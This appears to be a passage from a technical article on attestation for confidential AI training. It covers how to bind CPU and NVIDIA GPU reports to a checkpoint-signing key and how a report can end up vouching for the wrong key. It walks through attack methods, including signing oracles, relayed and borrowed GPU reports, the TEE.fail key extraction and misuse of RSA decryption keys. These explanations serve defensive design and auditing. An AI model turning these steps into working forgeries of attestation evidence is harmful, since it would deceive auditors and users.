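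Two labels, such as "client attestation" and "server attestation", would remove the problem without adding overhead. Earlier versions of the draft may not have needed them, because their binders may have covered different parts of the handshake and so differed even for the same key. According to the change log, the May version moved both sides to "a single shared transcript checkpoint". A program that implements the current formulas can protect itself by rejecting any peer that presents the program's own public key.

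### Reports that could pass for a checkpoint key's

The auditor of the training run now has to worry about reports that the same VM, with the same measurement, issued for TLS. Suppose the job used the simplest convention for its checkpoint key, the SHA-256 hash of the SPKI followed by 32 zero bytes. The table shows how other reports would compare with the job's report.

| Report | Report data | Could pass for the checkpoint key's report? |
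|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS, 2018 design or Gramine's legacy format | H(key), then padding | Yes, if the program uses SHA-256, the SPKI and zeros at the end |
| Gramine's standardized format | H(claims) | No, unless checkpoint keys also use a claims list without a purpose |
| dstack certificate | Key with a content type | No |
| Cocos AI | SHA3-512(DER key \|\| nonce) | No |
| TLS draft | Binder, rest of the field unspecified | No, if measured code computes the binder |
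| Node key in a Rust library for Gramine | SHA-256 of the raw 32-byte key | No, but it could pass for the hash of a raw Ed25519 key |

The Rust library in the last row, whose source is on docs.rs, uses this field to commit to a network node's key rather than a TLS key, also without a purpose label.

Under the 2018 design, the two reports can have exactly the same format. An auditor who mistakes the TLS key for the checkpoint key could then be deceived if someone got the TLS key to sign a checkpoint. An ordinary client could not do this over TLS 1.3, because the server signs a message that starts with 64 space characters and a fixed text. The company that runs the server may be able to. Sheffer and colleagues allow a split design in which the TLS software runs outside the protected environment and only the private key stays inside, so the software must ask the code inside for each signature.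 If that code signs whatever bytes it receives, the company can submit the hash of any model and get a signature that the auditor will accept as the training job's.

The labelled hash for the checkpoint key solves this without any change to the TLS software. Its input begins with the byte 01, and no DER key, CBOR list or CBOR map begins with that byte, so none of the RA-TLS reports can match it. A job that reuses the standardized RA-TLS format for its checkpoint key should add a claim stating the key's purpose, and the auditor should reject any list of claims without it. Using the TLS key for checkpoints would avoid the second report but bring back the risk from the split design. The auditor would also learn little from the certificate about when the key was in use, since Gramine's certificates are valid from 2001 to 2030 by default.

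A label does not help if the VM signs binders, or any other bytes, that a caller supplies from outside. In the draft, the shim may sit in the TLS library when the protected environment cannot be modified, and the host may control that library. The host could then submit the labelled hash for its own checkpoint key as a binder. Sheffer and colleagues recognise that a compromised host can obtain valid-looking evidence this way. They require the code inside the environment to check the binder against the public key whose private key it holds.

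The code inside can make that check only if it has the hash of the two hello messages, because the key used in the binder cannot be identified from the binder alone. The training VM should therefore accept only the hash of the hello messages from outside and compute the binder itself from that hash and its own TLS key. The host can still choose the hash it sends, but that value passes through both HMAC steps, so the host cannot make the result match the labelled hash of another key.

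## Carrying the commitment into a GPU's 32-byte nonce

The reports compared so far all come from CPUs, but the training job does nearly all of its arithmetic on GPUs. A CPU report covers the code in the VM but does not list the GPUs the VM uses. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, have a confidential mode in which they can sign their own reports, and the job can put 32 bytes into each report to tie it to the checkpoint key.

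### How an NVIDIA GPU signs a report

The GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM. NVIDIA has published little about the design, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it for the H100 in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, partly by instrumenting the open-source part of the driver. When the GPU starts, the driver inside the VM and a processor on the GPU negotiate a master key using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware devices. Keys derived from the master key encrypt data crossing the PCIe link between the VM and the GPU, because the host can read and alter anything on that link.

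The GPU uses SPDM for its reports too. A program in the VM picks a 32-byte nonce and passes it to NVIDIA's management library. The library calls the driver, and the driver asks the GPU for signed measurements, as a developer outlines in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum. The request is 37 bytes long:

4-byte header || 32-byte nonce || 1 byte that selects a certificate

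The GPU answers with its measurements, a random value of its own and data that identifies its firmware and driver version. It signs the request and the answer together, so changing the nonce afterwards would invalidate the signature. According to Gu and colleagues, the measurements are 64 records, each containing the hash of one component. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA's root, and the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

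The nonce is the only data the caller can add to a GPU attestation report, which has no equivalent of the CPU's 64-byte field. The documentation for *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_conf_compute_gpu_attestation_report*, NVIDIA's Python function for requesting a report, lists two parameters, the device and the nonce.

The report also doesn't describe the work the GPU did. Version 3 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 values that NVIDIA's verification software gives for each GPU, including the hardware model, a device identifier, firmware versions and whether debugging is on. None of them identifies a process or an AI model. The auditor has to learn what the GPU ran from the reviewed code in the VM, which sends the GPU its work.

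Several of NVIDIA's claims mention the "driver", but they do not verify the driver running in the VM. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS of TDX VMs with H100s on Google Cloud, explains that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A tampered driver could interfere with the SPDM session and undermine everything the GPU report seems to guarantee. The driver therefore has to be in the image that the CPU measures, or the measured code has to check the driver before loading it.

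### Getting from 64 bytes to 32

A programmer who wants the same commitment in both reports might pass the 64 bytes of report data to the GPU, but its nonce holds only 32. NVIDIA's Python function takes the nonce as a pointer with no length, so it can't detect the extra bytes, and half the value may be lost without an error. Passing a hash as hexadecimal text causes a similar problem, because a function that reads 32 bytes of the text gets only half the hash.

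What the programmer loses by keeping only the first 32 bytes depends on the layout of report data.

| Report data | First 32 bytes | What the GPU nonce no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 digest of all fields | Half of the digest | Nothing, but a collision takes 2^128 attempts instead of 2^256 |
| SHA-256 digest of all fields, then zeros | The whole digest | Nothing |
| SHA-256 key hash, then a 32-byte verifier's nonce | The key hash | The verifier's nonce |
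| SHA-384 key hash, then a 16-byte verifier's nonce | Two thirds of the key hash | The verifier's nonce and the rest of the key hash |

With the third layout, the company could answer today's challenge with a GPU report from the first day of the run, because the key hash has not changed since. Keeping the last 32 bytes instead would preserve the verifier's nonce but drop the key hash. With the second layout, it would leave only zeros, so every GPU report would have the same nonce.

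Hashing the whole commitment with a label avoids these problems:

GPU nonce = SHA-256("gpu-nonce", commitment)

The result is always 32 bytes long, every byte of the commitment affects it, and the rule does not depend on the layout. With TupleHash's length prefixes and a 32-byte commitment, the hash input is 46 bytes long:

01 48 "gpu-nonce" 02 01 00 [32-byte commitment]

If the commitment is a labelled SHA-256 digest, the job could safely use it directly as the GPU nonce. Hashing it again takes almost no compute, though, and lets the same rule cover 32-byte and 64-byte commitments. As with report data, the label helps only if the VM never passes on caller-chosen nonces.

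### An order that avoids a circular dependency

The auditor wants the GPU reports to depend on the job's key, and the CPU report to commit to the GPU reports. But if the GPU nonce is a hash of report data, and report data includes a hash of the GPU reports, the job needs the GPU reports to compute report data and needs report data to request the GPU reports. Guessing doesn't get around this, because the guess would have to match a hash.

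The job can avoid the circle by starting from a digest that depends on neither kind of report:

context = SHA-256("context", version, purpose, algorithm, key, job identifier, configuration hash, verifier's nonce)

GPU nonce = SHA-256("gpu-nonce", context)

The job sends the GPU nonce to every GPU and collects the reports. The measured code checks each report's signature, certificates, measurements and nonce, and stops if any check fails. It then computes

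report data = SHA-256("report-data", context, number of GPU reports, GPU report 1, GPU report 2, …) || 32 zero bytes

and requests the CPU report. The commas again stand for length-prefixed fields.

The auditor recomputes the context digest and the GPU nonce, checks the GPU reports against that nonce, then hashes everything again and compares the result with the CPU's report data. This requires the exact bytes of the GPU reports. Each report contains a random value from the GPU, so nobody can reproduce a lost one, and the company has to keep the originals along with their certificates.

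If the context digest leaves out the verifier's nonce, the reports could be old, though still newer than the key, because nobody could compute the GPU nonce before the VM generated the key. Leaving out the key would be worse, because the reports would be fresh but not bound to any key.

If the VM uses a random GPU nonce instead of deriving one, the GPU reports no longer depend on the job. The auditor cannot tell from the reports when the GPUs produced them and must trust that the measured code compared the nonces. The auditor would not notice a bug that made the code reuse last month's reports.

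If report data leaves out the GPU reports, the company can replace them later. Anyone with the published fields can compute the GPU nonce and ask another genuine GPU to sign it. The company could also leave out a GPU that had failed its checks. Including a hash of the GPU reports in report data fixes the set of reports.

The context digest is useful in report data even though the GPU reports already contain a nonce derived from it. Without the digest, the GPU reports would be the only link between report data and the key, so a job that started without any GPUs would have no link. And if the measured code didn't check the nonces and accepted GPU reports that someone had requested for another key, K_bad, report data would commit to K_bad.

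Another option is to request the CPU report first and derive the GPU nonce from its hash. This shows that the GPUs responded after the CPU, but the CPU report then does not commit to any particular GPUs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) instead describes a runtime that performs NVIDIA's attestation first, then collects its output with other information about the machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential VMs, includes the GPU evidence in a combined report for each machine and treats the CPU as the trust anchor.

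### Several GPUs and their switches

A training server typically has eight GPUs, and the job can send all of them the same nonce. Each GPU signs with its own key, so one GPU's report cannot be mistaken for another's. The auditor should still check that the reports contain as many different device identifiers as the job has GPUs, because faulty code could collect eight reports from one GPU. Comparing the reports byte by byte would not reveal this, since the GPU puts a new random value in each one.

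The job could instead hash each GPU's index into its nonce, which would tie each report to a position. This adds little because the hash in report data already fixes the order, and it makes the evidence harder to submit to services that expect one nonce per request. In a run over several machines, the nonces differ between VMs anyway, because each VM has its own key and therefore its own context digest.

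GPUs in one server exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, often through switch chips that can sign their own reports. Whether the auditor needs those reports depends partly on whether the switches can read the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware encrypts traffic between GPUs on multi-GPU Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100's. Where the links are not encrypted, the switches handle the model's data in plaintext, so the auditor should check them as well as the GPUs. Google Cloud's attestation service accepts evidence from both GPUs and switches, with separate formats for a single GPU, several GPUs, and a mode called protected PCIe.

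A switch can receive the same derived nonce as the GPUs, but the request may take a different route. For NVIDIA's switch trays, the documented request goes to the tray's management controller. The caller supplies the nonce and collects the measurements later. If only the data centre operator can reach that controller, the VM has to rely on the operator to forward the nonce and return the report. The switch's signature protects the report in transit and the nonce shows that the report is new, but neither shows that the switch connects this job's GPUs. For that, NVIDIA's list of claims has an optional entry identifying each GPU's connections to its switches. A verifier could compare these identifiers with the switches' own evidence.

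### What attestation services and drafts do with the nonce

Intel Trust Authority is an online service that checks attestation evidence and returns a signed token with the results. For a combined check, the client software collects evidence separately from the TDX VM and the GPU driver, then submits both (Intel, 2026). The service verifies the CPU evidence itself, normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and puts both results in one token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs.

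In Intel's sample token, the CPU's report data commits to the nonce "aaaaa" and a public key. Both GPUs have the same 32-byte nonce, and Intel gives no formula connecting it to the CPU-side values. For GPU-only checks, the client generates the GPU nonce. The token therefore shows that one service accepted both the CPU and GPU evidence, but to confirm that the evidence belongs to the same job, an auditor has to check separately how the GPU nonce was derived.

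Two of NVIDIA's claims concern the nonce, and Intel passes both on. The first, "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match", is true if the nonce in the report matches the one that NVIDIA calls the initial input to the GPU. In Intel's older request format, the caller submits both the GPU report and its nonce, so a match only means that the caller's two values agree. The second, "eat_nonce", contains the nonce itself. Intel calls this claim informational and does not recommend it for policies, the fixed rules that its service applies to evidence. That advice is reasonable because the nonce changes with each request, but the auditor still has to compare the nonce with the derived value.

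Tokens are also a poor substitute for the reports in a published record. Intel's sample token expires five minutes after it is issued, and an auditor who has only the token cannot recompute a hash over the raw GPU reports. The company should publish the reports and can add a token for convenience.

CENSUS could not use Intel's combined check on Google Cloud in April 2025 because of compatibility problems, so its engineers connected the two attestations themselves. Their server puts the client's nonce and the hash of its own TLS certificate into the CPU's report data. The client checks the CPU report, connects over TLS to the server with that certificate, and asks for a GPU attestation. The server then generates the GPU nonce and returns a signed result from the GPU check. The connected client knows that the result came from the attested VM, but an auditor who sees the files from a training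 run months later would find nothing in the GPU evidence that connects it to that VM.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines a common format for the results of checking a TDX VM and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nonces are optional, both for the whole result and for each component. If all components share a nonce, the verifier may repeat it at the top level of the result. Another optional field, "ear_all_submods_bound", records whether the components are "provably bound to each other", with the values "true", "false" and "unknown".

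The draft does not specify how a verifier should establish this or how anyone should derive the GPU nonce. In its sample result the field is "true", but the nonce at the top is 32 hexadecimal characters long and the GPU's nonce decodes to 48 bytes, which would not fit in an SPDM request. These values are only illustrative, and a reader cannot infer the missing rule from them. A relying party that acts on "true" is therefore trusting the verifier's unspecified method. Kostal and colleagues also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. Training jobs that split a model across GPUs usually depend on such sharing, so the profile's trust model does not fit them.

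*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) defines the evidence rather than the result, and its design resembles the last step of the order described here. A security chip or similar component on the server signs a token that contains a 32-byte nonce, its own measurements and a SHA-384 digest of the evidence from each device. Every device that can accept a nonce must use the same nonce. The verifier must reject any device evidence with a missing or different nonce, because otherwise whoever collects the evidence could combine a current token with an old device report.

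This draft is for operators who want to check whole servers, and it leaves attestation by the customer's VM out of scope. It has no place for a job's key, although a verifier could choose a nonce that commits to one. Sun and colleagues state that their profile does not prove where a device is physically connected or prevent relaying over the bus.

### Reports borrowed from another GPU

The order described here has the same limit. A matching nonce shows that a genuine GPU answered a request containing that value, but not that this GPU is attached to the VM or that the request came from the VM. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the GPU through tools on the host or through the server's management controller, and who can detach it from one VM and assign it to another. Kostal and colleagues note that a GPU can answer requests from inside or outside the VM. Their format includes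 a purpose field, "ear_nvidia_purpose", so that a relying party does not accept a result meant for something else.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem. They built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, and used it to extract the key that certifies a machine's TDX quotes. Intel still listed that machine as "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign quotes with any contents. They attacked two applications built on dstack, one for hosting Jupyter notebooks and one with a chat interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, even though their workloads ran without hardware protection.

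The attack used a genuine GPU report and did not break the GPU's signing key. A derived nonce would not have stopped it, because an attacker who can sign quotes can compute the context digest for their own key, send the right nonce to a GPU elsewhere, hash its report and sign the result. All the auditor's comparisons would succeed. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope.

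If the VM's code accepts GPU reports over the network, the company doesn't need to break a processor to supply reports from GPUs that the job never uses. Intel's service allows the GPU to be in a "local or remote" server, as long as the GPU's driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A valid combined token can therefore cover a VM in one machine and a GPU in another, so an auditor can't take it as proof that the GPU is attached to the VM.

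The attachment depends on the encrypted session between the GPU and the driver in the VM. Alibaba Cloud describes the same arrangement for its confidential GPU instances, where the host can reset the GPU but cannot read the data. If the driver requests the report through this session, the GPU that signs the report is the one that receives the job's work. The GPU's location then matters little, because even if the host forwarded the traffic to a GPU in another building, that GPU would both sign the report and receive the work.

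This holds only if the driver authenticates the GPU when the two agree on their keys. Otherwise a fake device on the PCIe bus could set up the session, read the model's weights and forward only the request for measurements to a genuine GPU, whose report would still contain the expected nonce. The GPU should therefore sign the key exchange with a key that NVIDIA has certified, and the software in the VM should check that the report comes from the same GPU.

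The auditor cannot observe any of this from outside, so must rely on the CPU report to identify the driver and the code that made these checks. The code should obtain every GPU report through its own driver and let the GPU accept work only after checking the report. For this purpose, the VM must set the GPU to a "ready" state before any workload can run. CENSUS notes that the GPU report does not include this state, so the auditor needs to find where the reviewed code sets it.

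Even correct reports describe the system only as it was when the job collected them. Kostal and colleagues assume that a VM's GPUs never change, and require the platform to block additions such as a GPU plugged in while the VM is running. But a GPU may fail during a training run, which may last for weeks. Its replacement has no session with the VM, so the driver has to negotiate new keys. The code should then collect new GPU reports and request a new CPU report before it sends the replacement any work.

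Under the newer TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard for PCIe devices, the CPU's security firmware authenticates the device and helps lock its configuration while the VM uses it. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to support this kind of attachment from Blackwell onwards, and Kostal and colleagues list TDISP among the modes in which a GPU can respond. The auditor could then rely on the CPU's firmware as well as the driver for the attachment, but would still need the GPU's own report to check the GPU's firmware.

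## How a report comes to vouch for the wrong key or purpose

A GPU report borrowed from another computer is genuine, and an auditor who accepts it is wrong only about where the GPU is. An auditor can make a similar mistake about keys with a CPU report. In most of the attacks below, the processor signs exactly the 64 bytes that software in the VM submitted, and someone then presents the report as evidence for a key, purpose or connection that the training job never intended. Ambiguous encodings, confused key types and partial comparisons can all cause this, but a job that avoids them is still exposed to the other attacks.

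### A service that signs whatever it receives

Suppose the training VM also runs a small health-check service. A monitoring program sends it 64 random bytes, the service copies them into report data, and the monitoring program checks that the signed report contains them. The programmer thinks of the 64 bytes as a nonce, but the company can send something else:

1. The company generates a key pair on an ordinary computer. Its public key is K_bad.
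2. The company computes the report data that the job would have used for K_bad, a labelled SHA-256 hash followed by 32 zero bytes.
3. It sends these 64 bytes to the health-check service as a nonce.
4. The service submits them to the processor and returns the report.
5. The company gives the auditor K_bad and the report.

The signature, the measurement and all 64 bytes are correct, so the auditor accepts K_bad, and the company can sign any model with it. Cryptographers call a service like this a signing oracle. The label in the hash does not prevent this, because it is public and the company computes the hash itself.

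The mistake is easy to make because each step is normal practice. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the platform, lists both the hash of a TLS key and a verifier's nonce among the usual contents of report data. According to the primer, a verifier who finds the key's hash there may conclude that the connection ends inside the attested VM. That conclusion fails if the same VM also copies any caller's nonce into the field.

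Accepting only 32-byte nonces does not help if the service pads them with zeros, since the result then has the same layout as the job's own report data. The service should instead hash the nonce with a label of its own:

report data = SHA-256("health-check", nonce) || 32 zero bytes

The monitoring program recomputes the hash before comparing, so the company no longer controls the output, though it can still choose the input. To forge a report for a key, the company would have to find a nonce and a key whose labelled hashes are equal, which takes about 2^128 attempts.

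A report doesn't show whether its data field holds a forwarded nonce or a hash that the job computed, so the auditor has to look for oracles in the code. This means following every path from the network to the attestation interface, including paths in monitoring tools and debugging pages that have nothing to do with checkpoints.

### One report presented for another purpose

Someone could still misuse reports from a VM without an oracle, because the VM may hold several keys. Suppose customers encrypt their training data to an RSA key that the VM generated, and the VM obtained a report containing the plain hash of that key's SPKI. The company could then present this report to the auditor as the one for the checkpoint key.

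The company still needs a signature from the encryption key. In RSA, decrypting and signing are the same calculation:

decryption: m = c^d mod n

signing: s = h^d mod n

Here n is the public modulus, d is the private exponent, c is a ciphertext and h is the padded hash of a file. If the VM returns the raw result of decrypting any ciphertext it receives, the company can submit the padded hash of any model as a ciphertext and get back a valid signature. A service that checks the padding of each decrypted message would refuse to return the signature, because it looks like random bytes. Elliptic-curve keys are less exposed. An X25519 key cannot sign, and a service that uses a P-256 key only for key agreement never performs the calculation needed to sign.

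If the hash includes a purpose label, the auditor's program fills in "checkpoint-signing", and the encryption key's report no longer matches. But the label does not restrict how the code uses the private key. If the job used one key for both purposes and requested a report under each label, both reports would be accurate, and the company could still get its signature from the decryption service. The measured code therefore needs a separate key for each purpose. The messages that a key signs should also carry a label, so that a signature on a login challenge cannot be reused as a signature on a checkpoint.

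A purpose can also include the name of a service. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, built a version of the internet's name system in which a server starting in a protected environment obtains a report covering its network address, public key and domain name. The name server, which also runs in protected environments, publishes the key only if the report satisfies the policy for that domain name. A key registered by one service therefore can't be used under another service's name, even if both run the same code.

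The name server also records policies, reports and certificates in a public log that nobody can rewrite. If a training company had to register its checkpoint keys in such a log, an auditor could see whether it had registered a second key for the same run. The scheme needs someone to operate the log and auditors who reject unlogged keys, which is a lot of work for a single run but reasonable for a provider with many runs.

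### A key that the attested code never held

Some companies keep their signing keys in dedicated hardware and would rather not have a new key for every job. Suppose the training code lets them supply a public key as a setting. The company passes in K_out, and the measured code adds the correct label, hashes the result and obtains a report. The company can then use its hardware to sign any model, including ones the job never produced.

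The encoding and the report are both correct here. The reviewed code did commit to K_out as a checkpoint-signing key, but the auditor wrongly assumes that the private key is inside the VM.

The standard test for possession of a private key is to ask for a signature on a random value. This doesn't help the auditor here because the company's hardware outside the VM can produce the signature, so a correct one shows only that someone holds the key. The check has to happen inside the VM. The measured code cannot commit to a key it doesn't hold if it generates the key pair itself, or if it computes the public key from a private key in its own memory immediately before hashing the public key.

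Sheffer and colleagues discuss the same problem in their TLS draft. A platform could generate its TLS key outside the protected environment, and a client could not detect this. They therefore require the evidence to include the hash of the public key. This stops an attacker from attaching an unrelated report to a connection, but the hardware signs the hash of an outside key like any other. The protection against outside keys comes from their additional rule that the code inside the environment should check the public key against the private key it holds.

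Verifiers that hand out secrets have the simpler option of encrypting them to the attested public key. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TEEVISOR, software that runs enclaves inside a confidential VM, with a key server that does this after checking a report. A party that had submitted someone else's key could not read the secrets. An auditor who only checks signatures has no secret to send, so depends on the code review.

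A key can also be in the right place and still be known to an attacker. Contrast's Coordinator, which verifies other workloads and issues their certificates, derives its keys from a secret seed. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025), a Coordinator recovering its state accepted the seed from whoever performed the recovery, without verifying it. An attacker could start a genuine Coordinator with a seed they chose, and its manifest would still pass validation. If the attacker also redirected network traffic to it, and the user did not compare its root certificate with a trusted copy, the attacker could issue certificates under that root and recover the secrets of workloads deployed afterwards. Edgeless Systems fixed the problem in version 1.4.1.

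A training job could have the same weakness if it resumed after a crash by deriving its old signing key from a seed that the company supplied. The code would hold the key in protected memory, but the company would also have a copy. Generating a new key after each restart avoids this, but gives the auditor one more report to check each time.

Even a key generated inside the VM is only as secret as the random numbers used to make it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, cites CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. It also mentions random number generators with cloned or rolled-back state. A report still passes verification if the key it vouches for is predictable, so the auditor should check that the code draws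 on more than one source of randomness.

### Bytes left over from an earlier request

Programs running under Gramine write their 64 bytes to one file and read the quote from another. Gramine's documentation warns that a program that reads the quote without first writing the bytes gets "incorrect or stale" report data. The C example in the same documentation does not check whether its write succeeded, so a program that copies it could get a quote with the wrong report data if the write fails.

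Suppose the job replaces its signing key K1 with K2 because the company fears that K1 has leaked. The write of K2's hash fails, the program ignores the error, and the new quote contains K1's hash. An auditor who tries to match the quote to K2 will reject it, and if nobody tries until the run is over, the job can no longer request a correct one. If K1 did leak, whoever has it now has a second quote for it, made after the company retired the key. An auditor who dated the quote by its publication would think K1 was still in use.

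Two threads in the same process can cause the same error without any failed write. One thread can write the key's hash, another can overwrite it with the hash of a nonce, and the first can then read a quote for the wrong value. Gramine keeps these files separate for each process, so programs need no locks between processes. Gramine's RA-TLS library, which uses these files, is not thread-safe.

A program should hold a lock from when it writes the report data until it has read the quote, and fill all 64 bytes each time so that no bytes remain from an earlier value. Most important, before publishing anything, it should compare the report data in the finished quote with the bytes it meant to submit. This comparison catches failed writes, races between threads, and errors in the code that passes the bytes along.

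Verifiers can have a corresponding fault. In August 2026, Cocos AI published an advisory for a verifier that could accept evidence from AMD machines with "nil, empty, or omitted reportData". Such evidence commits to no key, so the verifier could accept it with any key. Sardar and colleagues include the advisory, which has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, in their list. If either value is missing, a verifier should treat that as a failure, not as a reason to skip the comparison.

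### Another program in the same VM

An auditor can find these faults by reading the job's code. But a confidential VM also contains an operating system, drivers and perhaps logging or monitoring tools, and any of them that can reach the attestation interface can request a report. No encoding prevents this, because another program can run the same encoder on its own key and get a report with the right measurement and a correct labelled hash.

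In a paper for HAP '26, the *First Workshop on Holistic Architecture for Privacy in Clouds, Edges, and IoT*, Ishikura, Chikara and colleagues consider a common arrangement in which the kernel logs the hashes of the programs it loads, a virtual security chip signs a summary of the log, and the processor signs its own report. A verifier can then check how the VM booted but not which program built the report data. They also observe that nothing ties the key in the report data to the boot measurements.

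Their design puts a small certificate authority in the kernel. The program responsible for attestation, the agent, has a key of its own. The evidence includes the public keys of both the authority and the agent, along with the certifications, the verifier's nonce, the boot parameters and the kernel's log. The VM puts a hash of this whole bundle in report data:

D = H(E)

The verifier recomputes D from the bundle E and then examines the contents. The hash alone would add little protection, since any program can assemble a bundle, but a rogue program would also need the kernel to certify its key. The verifier must be able to recognise the kernel's authority, or the rogue program could invent its own. An attacker who controls the kernel can defeat the scheme.

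Another approach relies on the privilege levels in AMD's reports. *Arca* (2026), a design for confidential containers, treats the level in the report as the one at which the VM is running. This is safe only for level 0, the one level that software running at other levels cannot claim. Even level 0 is uninformative if the whole operating system runs there, because any program with access to the report interface can then obtain a level 0 report. The level becomes useful when a small trusted layer runs at level 0 and everything else runs at less privileged levels.

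TEEVISOR combines the privilege level with the identity of a component. A special enclave inside the VM requests a level 0 report with

report data = hash(public key, nonce, MRENCLAVE)

where MRENCLAVE is the enclave's measurement. The key server learns from the level that the request came through the most privileged software in the VM, and from the hash which enclave that software had dealt with. It then registers the public key and accepts later reports signed with it. The second fact depends on the first. Any program could put a trusted enclave's measurement into a hash, so the value is worth something only because the reviewed software at level 0 controls who can make the request.

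*PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client applications that call into protected environments, uses a different method to identify the program that issues the evidence, called the attester daemon. The kernel measures the daemon and the libraries it loads, and extends the result into register 11 of a security chip. The verifier replays the log to check the register. This check shows that the expected daemon was loaded, but not that it submitted a particular 64 bytes, unless the system also prevents other programs from doing so.

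Sheffer and colleagues recommend a general rule for environments with several applications. The interface that issues evidence should add an identifier for the caller, and the applications should be unable to impersonate one another. Because the hardware does not record which process made a request, the identifier has to go into report data, and a trusted component has to write it:

report data = H(caller identifier, caller's data)

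Applications then submit data to this component and lose direct access to the 64 bytes. The verifier has to know how the component identifies callers. A file name is a poor identifier if an attacker can replace the file, and a hash of the program's contents is better.

### A genuine report in someone else's connection

Even when a report contains the right bytes, an attacker can use it in a different connection. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), an IETF draft on remote attestation, distinguishes replay, relay and diversion attacks. In a replay, the attacker presents an old report from the same machine. In a relay, the attacker forwards a request to a genuine machine and presents its answer as their own. In a diversion, an attacker who has the attestation key of any machine in the world takes a connection meant for a particular provider and redirects it to that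 machine.

A fresh nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one. Suppose report data contains only the nonce. The auditor connects to the company's server and sends a nonce, the server forwards it to a genuine training VM, and the VM returns a valid report. The server passes the report to the auditor, who then believes that the encrypted connection leads into the VM, although it ends at the server, an ordinary computer.

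Committing to the server's TLS key as well makes the attack much harder, because the ordinary computer cannot complete the handshake without the private key. Older versions of Cocos AI worked this way. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker who extracted the private key could still relay the report, because Cocos AI tied the report to the key but not to the TLS connection. Extracting the key requires physical access to the server, a side-channel attack or an attack on the processor's speculative execution. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware.

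Sardar and colleagues found the problem with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks while assuming that the hashes and ciphers are sound. They modelled seven ways to tie evidence to a handshake: the client's random value from TLS, a separate attestation nonce, a value exported early in the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. Their goals were to tie the evidence to the shared secret from the key exchange, the key that encrypts the handshake, and the key that encrypts the application's data. They report that all seven are insecure, and that tying the evidence to the application's key may be impossible if attestation happens only during the handshake.

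These results assume an attacker who already has the server's TLS private key, and the models cover only server authentication without pre-shared keys. The analysis shows that attestation in the older Cocos AI design adds no protection once that key has leaked, which matters because attestation is supposed to work on hardware that someone else controls. It does not show that an outsider without the key can break the design over the network.

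The repair in Cocos AI 0.9.0 moves attestation to just after the handshake. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain that the client sends its nonce over the established connection, and both sides then compute

binding = Hash(public key || TLS-Exporter(label, nonce))

The exporter produces the same kind of keying material that Umbra hashes, so a report obtained over the attacker's connection to the VM does not match the auditor's connection to the attacker. Oina and Miladinovic describe the new evidence as "mathematically anchored" to its channel, which goes slightly beyond what published work has shown. Sardar's July 2026 draft recommends attestation after the handshake and reports no known attacks on it, but says a formal proof is still in progress.

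Researchers disagree about whether a report must depend on a connection's secrets. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, the researchers who found the flaw argue that evidence can be relayed unless it depends on exported values. Sheffer and colleagues hold that a hash of both hello messages, as in their draft, prevents relaying. Sardar and colleagues reply that it does not, because the draft's binder contains no shared secret.

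Whether a report can vouch for the wrong connection depends largely on where the TLS software runs. The server's share of the key exchange is Y = g^y, and anyone who knows y can compute the connection's keys. If measured code in the VM generates y and hashes only its own handshakes, an attacker who forwards the messages unchanged cannot read the traffic, and one who substitutes another share changes the hash. If the host can give the VM a hash of any hello messages, an attacker with control of the host can obtain a report for a connection they control.

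*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) relies on the same reasoning. Its system, TLSLatch, puts this value in the evidence:

b = H(Encode(server-role tag, group, Y))

The client and server agree on the group for the key exchange. Since Y is public, TLSLatch can read it from the handshake without changing the TLS library or extracting a secret. To ensure that Y came from inside the VM, TLSLatch attests a share only if it can match that share to an active TLS connection on the same machine, and it relies on an approved kernel and TLS library to generate and use y properly. The role tag also prevents a server's evidence from being reused as a client's.

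The table compares what an attacker needs to relay a report under each approach. In the last three rows, the VM's secret y for that connection would also be enough.

| Report data commits to | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A simple challenge service | Control of the auditor's connection |
| Nonce and TLS key | Cocos AI 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | The TLS private key |
| Hello messages and TLS key | Sheffer and colleagues' draft | The TLS private key, and a VM that accepts a hash of hello messages from outside |
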